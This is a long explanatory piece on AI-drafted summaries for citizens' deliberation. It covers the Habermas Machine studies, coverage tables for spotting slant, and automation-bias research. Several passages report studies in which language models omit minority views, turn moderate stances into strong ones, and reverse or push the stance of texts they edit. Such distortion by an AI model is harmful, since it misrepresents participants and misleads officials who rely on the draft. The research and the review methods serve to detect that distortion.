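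In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues give 32 candidates and the Schulze method as examples of the size and voting rule of the simulated election. The Schulze method compares the candidates in pairs, and one that beats every other candidate wins. If no candidate does, the method uses chains of victories, such as A beating B and B beating C, to choose a winner.

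Imagine five residents and three candidate statements about the road charge:

- A: introduce the charge.
- B: introduce it with an exemption for disabled drivers.
- C: don't introduce it until there are night buses.

The model predicts that two residents would rank these A, B, C, one would rank them B, A, C, and two would rank them C, B, A. Three of the five prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C. B wins even though only one resident puts it first, which is why the method is good at finding compromises.

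It also makes the result depend on the predictions. Suppose the model is wrong about one of the last two residents and predicts the ranking C, A, B. A then beats both B and C by three to two, so A wins. If only the winner goes to the group, the residents never see B, which would have beaten A in a real vote. They can still ask for the exemption in their critiques if someone thinks of it.

The critiques improved the statements. Across three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. People might simply favour a text they have spent more effort on, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, but the system used them for only some of the new statements. Participants ranked those statements higher than the ones written without the critiques.

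Participants in the minority also gained from the critiques. They made up 29% of a group on average. On a measure that places texts on a scale from one side of the question to the other, their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Tessler and colleagues think the first statement appealed to the majority and so drew critiques from the minority.

Participants who review a statement in private can't judge whether "most of us agree" is true, because they haven't seen what the others wrote, and none of these numbers measure this drawback. Each participant can tell whether the statement includes their own opinion, so together the five can check for all five opinions. Participants were also asked how far they agreed with a statement, and people can agree with a text that misrepresents the group. Their own views changed too, and in two-thirds of rounds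 they said the final statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did. Good arguments may have persuaded them, but they were still checking the text against an opinion that the text had helped to change.

### The comparison with human mediators

In the best-known result from the 2024 experiments, participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators, by 56% to 44%. The mediators were participants, not professionals. The researchers randomly picked one member from each of 75 groups of six, trained them, and promised them a generous bonus for each statement that their group liked best.

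The mediators did not receive critiques or revise their statements, so the comparison did not test a facilitator who reads a text back to the group, hears an objection and changes a sentence, which is much of what facilitators do when they check a summary. The comparison also involved small groups and short written opinions, not hours of conversation.

Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. This matters more for reviewing drafts than the 56%, because a clearly written summary can still misrepresent people's opinions.

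The Habermas Machine produced these results with Chinchilla, a language model that its developers now call "relatively small and dated", and today's models are far more capable. The Habermas Machine's narrow win over amateur mediators is therefore a poor guide to how a current system would compare with them, let alone with a trained facilitator. Organisers could use the same sequence of ranking, critique and revision with any system that writes drafts.

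### Changes the developers suggest

Tessler and colleagues suggested in 2026 that a human facilitator could use a tool like the Habermas Machine to write drafts, then edit them before sharing them with the group. They have not tested this. The facilitator, who sees the whole discussion, could correct obvious faults before participants spend time on them. If participants still ranked and criticised the edited drafts, they could catch some of the facilitator's mistakes, especially if they could see the unedited versions.

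They also propose letting participants see the predicted rankings and correct them. In the example above, the fifth resident would see C, A, B and change it to C, B, A, which would put the compromise back in front. But nobody can correct a ranking without reading the statements in it. The machine's statements averaged 126 words in the comparison with human mediators, so thirty-two of them would come to about 4,000 words. Reading them would take about 16 minutes, when the whole question took 15. Participants could realistically check only the top few.

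Larger groups make every kind of review harder. Tessler and colleagues point out that a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions is already difficult to check, for example for opinions the system invented. To address this, they propose working in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The system would then look for common ground among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters.

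This lets each resident check the result by reading 21 short texts instead of 1,000 opinions. They could compare their own table's statement with what they wrote, their cluster's statement with those of its ten tables, and the final statement with those of the ten clusters. But summarising in layers can also drop a widely shared concern. If one resident at every table raises the night buses and every table's statement leaves them out as a lone opinion, the final statement will not mention a concern that 100 residents share. The later checks would miss the omission, because each statement would match the ones below it.

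Participants' time limits how much they can review, however good the drafts are. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* treats the limit on how much text a model can take in as a shrinking obstacle, but the limit on people's time is not shrinking in the same way. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on delegating deliberation to AI representatives, points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. A procedure that asks everyone to review everything may get reviews only from people with time to spare.

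### Sorting ideas as part of deliberating

Chwalisz and colleagues raise an objection that applies even when the draft is accurate and the reviewer is careful. They see an assembly as a place where people practise skills that democracy needs, such as reasoning, listening and reaching a shared judgement. They compare these skills to muscles, which weaken without use. Sorting ideas into themes is one way to practise them. Members who argue about whether the night buses belong under "transport" or "fairness" learn what the others care about and why. If software does the sorting and a facilitator approves it, the members get a good summary but miss that argument.

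Practitioners told Chwalisz and colleagues that discussions lose energy when AI takes over making sense of them. One described the danger as a "layer of plastic wrap" between participants and the encounter. More careful review does not answer this objection. Chwalisz and colleagues criticise the Habermas Machine more strongly because its participants never deal with each other directly, and they doubt that the result counts as deliberation.

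Most of this evidence is testimony from people who run assemblies. They have watched many groups at work, but some make their living from tasks that AI might take over. Chwalisz and colleagues hypothesise that decisions are better when the process strengthens members' skills. A facilitator at the Finnish assembly worried that members might take less care over their texts if they saw them as raw material for AI, but no member had said so.

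The same authors nevertheless support having AI write a first summary for the group to revise, particularly in large or multilingual assemblies such as the one in Esch. They judge a tool by whether it helps people practise a skill or does the work for them.

Much depends on what members may revise. If a summary arrives under four headings and members can only correct the sentences below them, the software has already sorted the ideas. Members need permission and enough time to break up a heading, move an idea or start a new theme. Dembrane is experimenting with a more open format, a map that links similar arguments and leaves unusual ones at the edges for members to explore. Software still determines which arguments count as similar, but members can draw their own conclusions from the map.

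The Finnish assembly offers some evidence against the strongest version of the objection. ChatGPT sorted the roughly 120 recommendations and members reworked them. The facilitators did not suggest that the sorting had spoiled the result, and the final vote was unanimous. But the surveys covered the quality of the texts and the discussion. Neither they nor the Habermas Machine experiments measured whether participants had become better at reaching a shared judgement. Organisers could test this by having some tables sort their own ideas while others revise an AI system's sorting, then giving every table a new problem to sort without help.

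Assemblies can divide the work between participants and AI. A table of eight people can sort its own ideas in an afternoon, so organisers could use AI drafting only to combine the tables' results. Each table could then check how the combined draft handles its themes.

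## What slant in an AI draft looks like

A reviewer can spot some faults in an AI draft just by reading it, but can find others only by knowing what participants said. The examples below return to the twelve residents and the road charge. Seven are in favour, three are against because night-shift workers have no buses, and two are in favour only if disabled drivers are exempt.

| Fault | Example | What the reviewer needs |
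|---|---|---|
| Invented content | "Some residents asked for a discount for electric cars", when nobody did | The transcript, or someone who was at the table |
| Omission | The draft does not mention night buses | A list of what residents said, made from their own contributions |
| Changed emphasis | Three sentences on cleaner air and four words on night shifts | A count of how many residents raised each point |
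| Loaded wording | "A fair contribution from drivers", or "a tax on night workers" | The draft, and ideally a reader from each side |
| Order | Every objection comes at the end, after "however" | The draft |
| Overstated agreement | "Residents back a road charge", when two of them attached a condition | Each resident's position, with any conditions |

Invented content is false, so it isn't framing slant as defined here, but a reviewer still has to look for it. Overstated agreement can be either a false claim or framing slant. "All residents agree" is false of these twelve people, while "there was broad support" is vague enough to defend.

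Outright invention seems to be fairly rare now. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) checked 41,331 summaries of news articles made by three web browsers. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something the article neither confirmed nor refuted, mostly because of loose rewording or added background. A news article usually has one author, though, so an AI summarizing a group discussion has many more chances to attribute a view to the wrong people.

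Reboot Democracy calls for readers to be able to trace any AI synthesis back to the underlying evidence. If every sentence in a draft links to the part of the transcript it came from, a reviewer can quickly find anything the AI invented. These links don't reveal omissions, because an omitted point has no sentence in the draft. To find omissions, the reviewer needs links from each contribution to the place where the draft addresses it.

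### Three accurate drafts

Imagine that four of the seven supporters want cleaner air and the other three want quieter streets. Each of these drafts is true:

- Draft A: "Most residents support charging drivers to enter the centre. They mentioned cleaner air and quieter streets. Some residents had concerns."
- Draft B: "Residents disagreed about a road charge. People who work night shifts have no buses and must drive, so some residents oppose the charge. Others would accept it only if disabled drivers were exempt. The rest were in favour."
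- Draft C: "Nine of the twelve residents support a road charge, two of them only if disabled drivers are exempt. Three residents oppose it."

An official who read only Draft A would probably introduce the charge. The same official might drop it after reading only Draft B, or introduce it with the exemption after reading only Draft C.

A careful reader has some reason to be suspicious of the first two drafts. "Some residents had concerns" leaves the concerns unspecified, and Draft B mentions the largest group last. Draft C looks much more careful. Its numbers are exact and add up to twelve, and it includes the condition about disabled drivers. A reviewer who has only the text might well approve it.

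A coverage table lists what participants said and shows how much of it each draft includes:

| What residents said | Residents | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support the charge, for cleaner air | 4 | Position and reason | Position only | Position only |
| Support the charge, for quieter streets | 3 | Position and reason | Position only | Position only |
| Oppose the charge, because night workers have no buses | 3 | Neither | Position and reason | Position only |
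| Support the charge only if disabled drivers are exempt | 2 | Neither | Position and condition | Position and condition |
| Residents covered in full | 12 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

Draft C covers only two residents in full. It gives the correct number of opponents, three, but leaves out the night buses, so readers wouldn't think of adding a bus service. The reviewer can see the omission in the third row and ask for one more sentence.

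The table works because it separates positions from reasons. If it only recorded whether a draft mentioned each resident in some way, Draft C would score twelve out of twelve.

The totals are a poor score, however. Adding the words "for cleaner air" to Draft C would raise its total from two to six, but the draft would still leave out the buses. The table also doesn't show slant that comes from order and emphasis. Draft B includes everyone's position, but it gives the three opponents 17 words and the seven supporters five. To catch this, a reviewer could add to the table the number of words each view gets and the sentence in which it first appears.

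The reviewer should fill in the first two columns before reading the draft. A reviewer who reads Draft C first is likely to list supporters, opponents and an exemption, and then find that the draft covers all of them.

### Coverage checks by software

Filling in the table by hand takes a few minutes for twelve residents but is hardly possible for forty groups. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) introduces a similar check that runs automatically. A language model reads only the summary of a debate and tries to reconstruct what each speaker said, which it can't do for a speaker the summary left out. Software then compares each reconstruction with the original speech.

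An invented debate about office spending illustrates the advantage of scoring a summary against each speaker separately. John supports spending more on doughnuts, Paul calls it a waste of money, and Ringo would rather have pastries. On a standard measure of similarity to the debate as a whole, a summary that left Ringo out scored 0.71, while a fair paraphrase of all three scored only 0.62. Averaging separate scores for each speaker put the paraphrase ahead, at 0.56 to 0.51. The whole-debate scores had mostly reflected the use of the same words.

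Three people checked the model's reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them correct. That is accurate enough to show a reviewer where to look. But an assembly's summaries, unlike parliamentary ones, usually do not name the speakers, so the software would have to look for each point instead of each person.

*REFER* (2025) describes a point-by-point check that uses three models. The first sorts the opinions and counts how often each occurs, the second compares the draft with the counts, and the third revises the draft. The check depends on the first model's list. If that list puts the night buses under "transport concerns", the second model will accept a draft that mentions only transport concerns. Someone who was present at the deliberation should check the list as well as the draft.

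### Whose views go missing

Cunningham and colleagues applied their method to 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. Five models summarised each debate: GPT-5, two Claude models and two smaller models that anyone can download. How well a summary represented a speaker depended partly on when they spoke. The Claude models represented early speakers better, while the two small models represented the last speakers better and left out many in the middle. Speaking order had little effect on GPT-5's summaries.

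Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" had no significant effect on the bias. The order of speaking mattered much less when the models first summarised each speech separately, under headings such as position, argument and proposal, and then combined the summaries heading by heading. Points can still drop out at each stage, so organisers who use this method need to check the final draft against the original contributions.

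The Claude summaries also included more of what left-of-centre parties had said. Most of the difference came from omissions rather than misattributed claims, so checking each sentence against the transcript would not reveal it.

Speakers of languages other than English were also represented less well in the Claude summaries, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. The translations may have lost some of the meaning, and the similarity measure is less reliable for languages with little text online. Still, the result is a good reason for a multilingual assembly such as the one in Esch to have speakers of each language check the draft.

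*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) deals more directly with summarising ordinary people's views. It collected written answers from 300 Americans to each of ten questions about public and social issues, such as health insurance and tipping. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions and then rated an AI summary of the answers. The researchers trained a scoring model on these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models.

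To study minority views, researchers collected 1,000 new answers to each of two questions and asked respondents whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. Summaries represented those who said yes less well than the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 for the question about tariffs and about 0.02 for the one about how AI had changed people's lives.

The researchers also used software to find answers that were unusual in content. Across all ten questions, the summaries represented these answers worse by 0.036 on average, compared with 0.001 for groups of answers picked at random. The gaps are small, and they come from a scoring model that correlates only moderately with people's ratings (about 0.48). But they appeared with all 18 models, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

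An average can also hide how the loss is distributed. A gap of 0.036 could mean that the summaries stated every unusual answer a little vaguely, or that they represented most of them well and omitted a few. The second is worse for an assembly, because members can still ask about a vague point in the plenary.

The people who felt they were in the minority and the people who actually were in it were largely different, with an overlap of less than 10%. Some people felt outnumbered although many others had written much the same thing. Others had unusual views without knowing it, such as the person who thought tariffs helped to restart conversations about race. If a facilitator asks whether anyone feels the draft has left out a minority view, the first group may speak up, but the second has no reason to. A list of everyone's points would include both groups' views.

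The introduction of *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* lists bias from the order of the answers among its findings, but the test in its appendix, which used two models and up to 1,000 short answers, found no consistent effect. This does not necessarily conflict with the result from the European Parliament, where speeches were longer and the size of the effect varied greatly between models. Organisers can check for this bias by shuffling the contributions, running their system again and comparing the drafts.

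The models that produced these summaries are all at least a year old. Newer models may leave out less, but organisers should test that on their own material before relying on it.

### When the draft changes what people meant

A draft can include everyone's views and still misstate them. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) tested whether a view keeps its strength as it passes through a language model. They gave a model a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five positions from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The model wrote a short argument for that position. The same model, with no memory of the first step, then read the argument and judged which position it expressed.

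None of the nine models tested on 112 propositions recovered the original position more than 70% of the time. They did worst on moderate views. GPT-5.4 recovered "agree strongly" in 99.6% of cases, but plain "agree" in only 14.7% and plain "disagree" in 13.6%. Most of the moderate views it failed to recover came out as the strong version of the same view. Asking the model to check its work and giving it more time to reason raised the overall rate from 59% to 78%, but strengthening the view remained the most common error.

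An assembly's members write or speak for themselves, so the first step has no equivalent there, but a model still has to read their words before it can summarise them. Liu and colleagues examined the two steps separately for one proposition, that people should abandon the use of AI, by having nine people read 100 of the arguments. When GPT-5.4 had written an argument for "disagree", most of the human readers did not take it for strong disagreement, but the model consistently did. The result covers only one proposition, but it suggests that models may overstate the strength of views that people have expressed clearly enough.

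An AI draft could easily turn conditional support into plain support. A resident who says "I suppose I could live with it, if they sort out the disabled drivers" has agreed about as weakly as possible. A draft that counts this resident among those who "support a road charge" leaves out both the reluctance and the condition. Simulated discussions show a similar tendency. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) had AI agents start from the answers that members of 100 human groups had given to a logic puzzle. In the most closely matched comparisons, the AI groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. Those agents were not drafting anything, but the result is a warning against using simulated members to estimate how far a real group agrees.

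Models can also push a text towards one side. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute, tested nine models on 13 contested topics. The researchers asked the models to improve social media posts or turn short arguments into posts, while keeping the user's voice and meaning. Software scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the edit.

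On most topics, the edits moved texts in a consistent direction. Some went so far that the software put the new text on the other side of the issue. These are the rates for GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study:

| Topic | Texts against that became in favour | Texts in favour that became against |
|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Feminism | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Climate change | 14.9% | 0.6% |
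| Minimum wage | 8.2% | 1.2% |
| School uniforms | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Death penalty | 1.6% | 11.2% |

Some of the smaller models did much worse. Gemma 3, in its 12-billion-parameter version, reversed 61% of the posts against feminism.

The software misclassified about one in six of the human-written texts on gun control and feminism, so the exact rates are uncertain. It might also classify a cheerful tone as support, since the models had to make some posts more polished or engaging. That can't explain the results on the death penalty, where most reversals were toward opposition.

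The examples suggest that sarcasm causes some of these reversals. One person mocked a warning about cracking ice and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. The edited version reported thinning Arctic ice and called for climate action. Assembly members use sarcasm too, and a transcript doesn't record their tone of voice. The percentages show that telling an AI to preserve meaning is not enough to stop it from reversing someone's view. They don't predict how often an AI draft will do so, because summarising a discussion differs from polishing a single post.

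Organisers can't reliably predict the direction of the slant from a model's answers to opinion questions. Tsirtsis and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the views in models' answers and the way the models' edits shifted other people's texts. On atheism, the answers were positive, but the edits tended to shift posts against it.

The slant can also come from the instructions given to the model. The same researchers examined a feature on the social network X in which the AI model Grok explains users' posts. They gave it 39 posts for abortion rights and 39 against, using the instructions X had published. Grok supported the posts against abortion much more often. Most of the difference came from one line, which told it to challenge "mainstream narratives if necessary". Without that line, the bias was no longer statistically significant. Reviewers should therefore be able to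 see the instructions behind a draft. For example, an instruction to "focus on workable proposals" sounds harmless, but it might lead the model to leave out complaints that come without a solution.

Small shifts may matter more if they build up. In the study's simulations of social networks, where people responded to one another's edited posts, the average opinion eventually moved by up to 8.9 times the initial shift. An assembly has a similar loop when it discusses an AI draft and then receives a new draft based on that discussion, but the loop runs for only a few rounds and members also talk to each other directly.

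A draft can shift emphasis without favouring either side. *DOCKET* (2026) compares comments that AI models wrote on proposed US regulations with comments from the public. About 60% of the points in the AI comments concerned procedure and less than 1% concerned personal experience. In the public's comments, 16% of the points concerned procedure. The models were writing their own comments, so this is only indirect evidence about summaries. A summary that shifted emphasis in the same way could be true and cover every point, but be much easier to ignore. For example, it would turn "my sister finishes work at two in the morning and walks home" into "residents raised concerns about transport provision".

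### Faithful or balanced

A reviewer who wants to remove slant has to know what an unslanted draft would look like, but for many subjects no wording is neutral to everyone. Supporters of the road charge might call it a clean-air charge, while opponents might call it a tax on night workers. "Road charge" sounds plainer, but supporters could object that it refers to the cost and not the purpose. The draft can include both sides' terms with attribution, but it still needs a heading, and one of the terms has to come first.

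Tsirtsis and colleagues use a simple formula that helps to show the difficulty. It treats an edit as a mixture of the person's opinion and a point the AI system treats as neutral:

edited opinion = *m* × original opinion + (1 − *m*) × neutral point

Here *m* is the share of the original opinion that the edit keeps. Suppose one resident is at 0.2, fairly strongly against the road charge, and another is at 0.8, equally strongly in favour. If *m* is 0.8 and the system's neutral point is 0.7, the opponent's view becomes 0.30 and the supporter's becomes 0.78. The edit favours the charge because it moves the opponent's view 0.10 towards it and the supporter's only 0.02 away.

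If we move the neutral point to 0.5, the edit shifts both residents toward it by 0.06, the opponent to 0.26 and the supporter to 0.74. Neither side gains, but the draft makes both residents sound milder than they were. A draft can therefore treat both sides equally and still misrepresent them. Real edits are less regular than this example, and Liu and colleagues found that moderate views got stronger.

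A draft can therefore be slanted by departing either from what participants said or from an even balance between the sides. Fidelity and balance often conflict. If eleven of twelve residents support the charge, a faithful draft will spend most of its length on their reasons, and an outsider may think it one-sided. A draft that gives each side half the space looks fair but makes one resident's view seem as common as that of the other eleven.

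An AI summary can become more balanced by being less faithful to its source. Xia and colleagues found that the browsers' news summaries were often more neutral than the articles, and that they toned down anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it. Microsoft Edge made 53% of right-leaning articles more neutral but only 34% of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Perplexity's Comet treated the two sides about equally. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, tested older and smaller models and found that summaries changed the tone of the source in about 22% of cases, most often from negative to neutral in news interviews and from positive to neutral in product reviews.

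Members of an assembly may want its statement to convey their anger, even though many newspaper readers would welcome a calmer text. If the three opponents were furious that the city had cut the night buses, "some residents noted the limited night service" is a poor account of what they said.

A text can also seem neutral without representing people well. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, raters scored a summary's neutrality separately from how far it reflected their own view. The 18 models differed by only about 0.02 on neutrality but by 0.05 to 0.1 on the other measures. Organisers would therefore learn little about which model leaves people out by comparing how neutral the drafts sound.

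Reviewers can check whether a draft is faithful by reading the transcript, for example if they disagree about whether anyone mentioned night buses. They also need a rule for judging emphasis. A draft could divide space by how many people raised each point or by how long they discussed it, or it could give every distinct reason equal space. For the road charge, the first rule gives more space to cleaner air, and the last gives the buses and the exemption as much space as any other reason. The organisers or the group should choose the rule before the first draft arrives, so that reviewers don't pick whichever one suits their own opinions.

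Balance is harder to delegate, since reviewers have nothing comparable to check it against. An organiser can ask the narrower question of whether the people who hold a view would accept a sentence as a description of it. Those people can usually answer that themselves. If an opponent reads "some residents noted the limited night service" and says that it misses the point, the reviewer has a specific sentence to fix without needing a theory of neutrality.

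A faithful draft will also reproduce any slant in the discussion. If nobody in the room works nights, night buses may never come up, and the draft will rightly leave them out. A reviewer who notices the gap should raise it with the group while there is still time to discuss it. Adding a sentence about night workers for balance would be inventing content, because the draft is supposed to report what residents said.

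## Whether reviewers notice faults in AI drafts

Researchers have tested whether pilots, doctors, teachers and paid online workers notice mistakes in a machine's advice, and whether people notice them when writing essays with an AI assistant. None of these experiments asked a facilitator to review a slanted summary of a discussion. In Esch and Finland, members corrected AI texts about their own discussions, but the organisers did not measure how many faults the members missed. Estimates of what facilitators would catch therefore have to come from other settings, some of which resemble an assembly more than others.

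### Automation bias in aviation and medicine

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, where computers were taking over more of the flight monitoring. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students who each flew eight simulated flights. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of the students also had an automated monitor that signaled when to press. The researchers told them that the monitor sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

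The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. Missing something because a machine does not flag it is called an omission error. On six other occasions, the monitor gave instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed them 3.92 times on average. Following a machine's wrong advice is called a commission error.

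Reviewers of AI drafts can make both kinds of error. A facilitator makes an omission error if they never think of the night buses because the draft leaves them out. They make a commission error if they approve "residents back a road charge" although two residents attached a condition. The students had an easier job because they could check the monitor by glancing at a gauge, while a facilitator may have to search an hour of transcript to check a draft.

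Students with the monitor still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. AI drafts might similarly be more accurate on average than a tired note-taker's summary, while making reviewers less likely to notice what the drafts omit.

The students underestimated how often the monitor announced events, guessing about 81% when the true figure was 94%. But those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. A facilitator could easily feel the same about a drafting system that the organisers bought to save staff time.

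Doctors are prone to automation bias too, even after years of practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

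Similar errors occur outside the laboratory. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and some patients received drugs they did not need.

According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, automation bias is more likely when people have a heavy workload, a complex task or little time, or when they are confident in the system. Various measures reduce it, but none reliably removes it. A facilitator who receives a summary of forty tables' discussions ten minutes before the plenary is working under at least the first three of these conditions.

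### Why a second reviewer may not help

An obvious remedy is to have two people check each draft. Skitka tested this in the flight simulator with 144 students, 48 of whom flew alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons, and both students were responsible for watching the instruments. The co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

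The pairs did not do measurably better than the students who flew alone. Across the whole experiment, crews missed an average of 1.85 (31%) of the six events that the monitor failed to announce. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, so a second student should have prevented about two-thirds of the omission errors. Crews also followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, again with no significant difference between pairs and individuals.

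Skitka discusses social loafing, people's tendency to make less effort on a shared task, as a reason to doubt that a second person would help. The multiplication problems may also have kept the co-pilots too busy. In either case, both members of each pair were watching the same monitor, so a missing alert could mislead them both. A parallel simulation with professional pilots in two-person crews also found automation bias, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

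A review panel could have the same weakness. If five members each skim a draft, trusting the others to read it closely, they may catch no more faults than one member would. They might do better if each worked separately and compared the draft with a different table's discussion, since they would have different information and nobody else to rely on.

A reviewer's memory of the discussion is also only a partly independent check on a draft. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with modern electronic displays. When the pilots explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected signals that had not been there. A facilitator who reads that a table "broadly supported" a road charge might similarly start to remember broad support. Pilots who felt personally accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempts to make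 pilots accountable had no significant effect on performance.

### Errors that people catch and errors that they miss

A much larger experiment shows how much detection depends on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly read from tables in company reports. Companies report these emissions by year and by category, such as emissions from their own operations or from the electricity they buy. The researchers wrote the AI readings themselves to control the errors.

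Each worker saw ten tables and marked each reading as correct or incorrect. The researchers scored the last seven, of which four had a wrong reading and three a right one. Detection rates varied enormously. The last column of this table adds the closest equivalent in an AI draft, which is only an analogy:

| Supposed AI reading | What the worker had to do | Judged correctly | Closest equivalent in an AI draft |
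|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | Compare the number with the table | 82% | A misquoted or invented remark |
| Number from the wrong year or category | Find the right cell | About 77% | A view attributed to the wrong people |
| Number that does not meet the rules for what counts | Understand and apply the rules | 31% | An omission or a slanted emphasis |
| Correct number that looks wrong | Know two ways of counting emissions from bought electricity | 21% | A sound draft that looks slanted |

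Workers chose between two answers, so random guessing would have caught about half of the errors in the third row. Most of them wrongly believed these readings were correct, rather than just being unsure. The rules were on the screen the whole time, so giving reviewers written guidance does not ensure that they can apply it.

Framing slant is probably one of the errors that take understanding to catch. "Most residents support a road charge" matches the transcript, just as the wrong emissions figure appeared in the table. To object to either, the checker has to know what the text should have included. But the 31% can't be used to estimate how often facilitators would notice slant, because the rates rest on very few tables and applying emissions accounting rules has little in common with judging what matters in a conversation. The experiment also had no group that read the tables without AI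 suggestions, so some workers may have made the same mistakes on their own because the tables were hard.

### The effort of correcting an error

Beck and colleagues also varied what workers had to do when they found an error. Half only had to mark the reading as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right value. Workers who had to enter the value let more wrong readings pass (undercorrection) but rejected fewer right ones (overcorrection).

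Having to supply corrections did not lower overall accuracy, which was 68% among workers who had to do so and 66% among the others. The difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for workers' backgrounds, attitudes and time spent. Beck and colleagues interpret the drop in corrections as a sign that people avoid extra work. Some probably did, but a person who has to supply the right answer may also realise that they don't have one and withdraw an objection that was only a hunch.

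Two invented reviewers illustrate why accuracy alone is a poor measure. Each checks seven AI drafts, of which four are slanted and three are sound:

| | Slanted drafts caught | Slanted drafts passed | Sound drafts rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who objects easily | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 of 7 |
| Reviewer who objects rarely | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 of 7 |

Both reviewers make five correct decisions, but they expose the group to different risks. If members will discuss and amend the drafts, they may be able to repair a slanted one, so rejecting a sound draft could be the worse mistake. If the group votes straight after the review, a slanted draft that passes may decide the result.

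Correcting a draft takes much more effort than typing a number. To add a missing sentence about night buses, a facilitator has to find the remark, work out how many residents agreed and fit it into the text, so they are probably more tempted to let the omission pass.

Beck and colleagues promised half of the workers a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%, but this had no clear effect on their performance. The bonus was small and most people could not win it, so a larger one might have worked, though it would not have taught anyone the accounting rules.

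People judged the last seven readings the same way whether the first three were all correct or all wrong. A short run of good drafts may therefore not be enough to make a reviewer less careful. However, the task involved only ten tables, while a facilitator might use the same drafting system for months.

### Attitudes towards AI

A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about their attitudes towards AI and automation. Beck and colleagues found that these answers predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Sceptics caught more errors than people who were favourable to AI and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct readings.

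The difference remained after the researchers accounted for demographics and time spent. It is still a correlation, because nobody can randomly assign people to be sceptical, and sceptics might differ in some other way that makes them better at checking numbers. Even so, the finding is a concern for assemblies, because staff who volunteer to review AI drafts are likely to be those who like the software.

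Preferring reviewers who are sceptical of AI would also be too simple. *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, an experiment with slanted AI search results about ranked-choice voting, found that people who already trusted AI were less susceptible to the slant, while those who believed that machines are generally more objective than people were more susceptible. People can trust a tool because they know what it does well or because they assume that computers have no opinions. The second reason seems more dangerous in a reviewer.

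### Teachers who reviewed a proposed grade

The workers in the emissions experiment had no special expertise. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested 1,339 Greek schoolteachers on a task from their own profession. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with five answers, a checklist showing which answers were right, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers told each teacher, at random, either that a colleague had proposed the grade or that an AI system had, and the teacher then gave their own grade.

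The proposed grade was always wrong by three points. For some teachers, the pupil had four right answers and deserved 8, so the grade was too harsh. For others, the pupil had one right answer and deserved 2, so it was too lenient. These are the average distances between the teachers' own grades and the deserved ones:

| Proposed grade | Deserved grade | Proposed by a colleague | Proposed by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
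| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers left more of the harsh error in place when they thought it came from AI. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 0.30 points, or 22% of the distance for a colleague's grade. For lenient grades, they found no significant difference between AI and a colleague, though that estimate was imprecise. A combined analysis confirmed that the AI label affected harsh and lenient errors differently.

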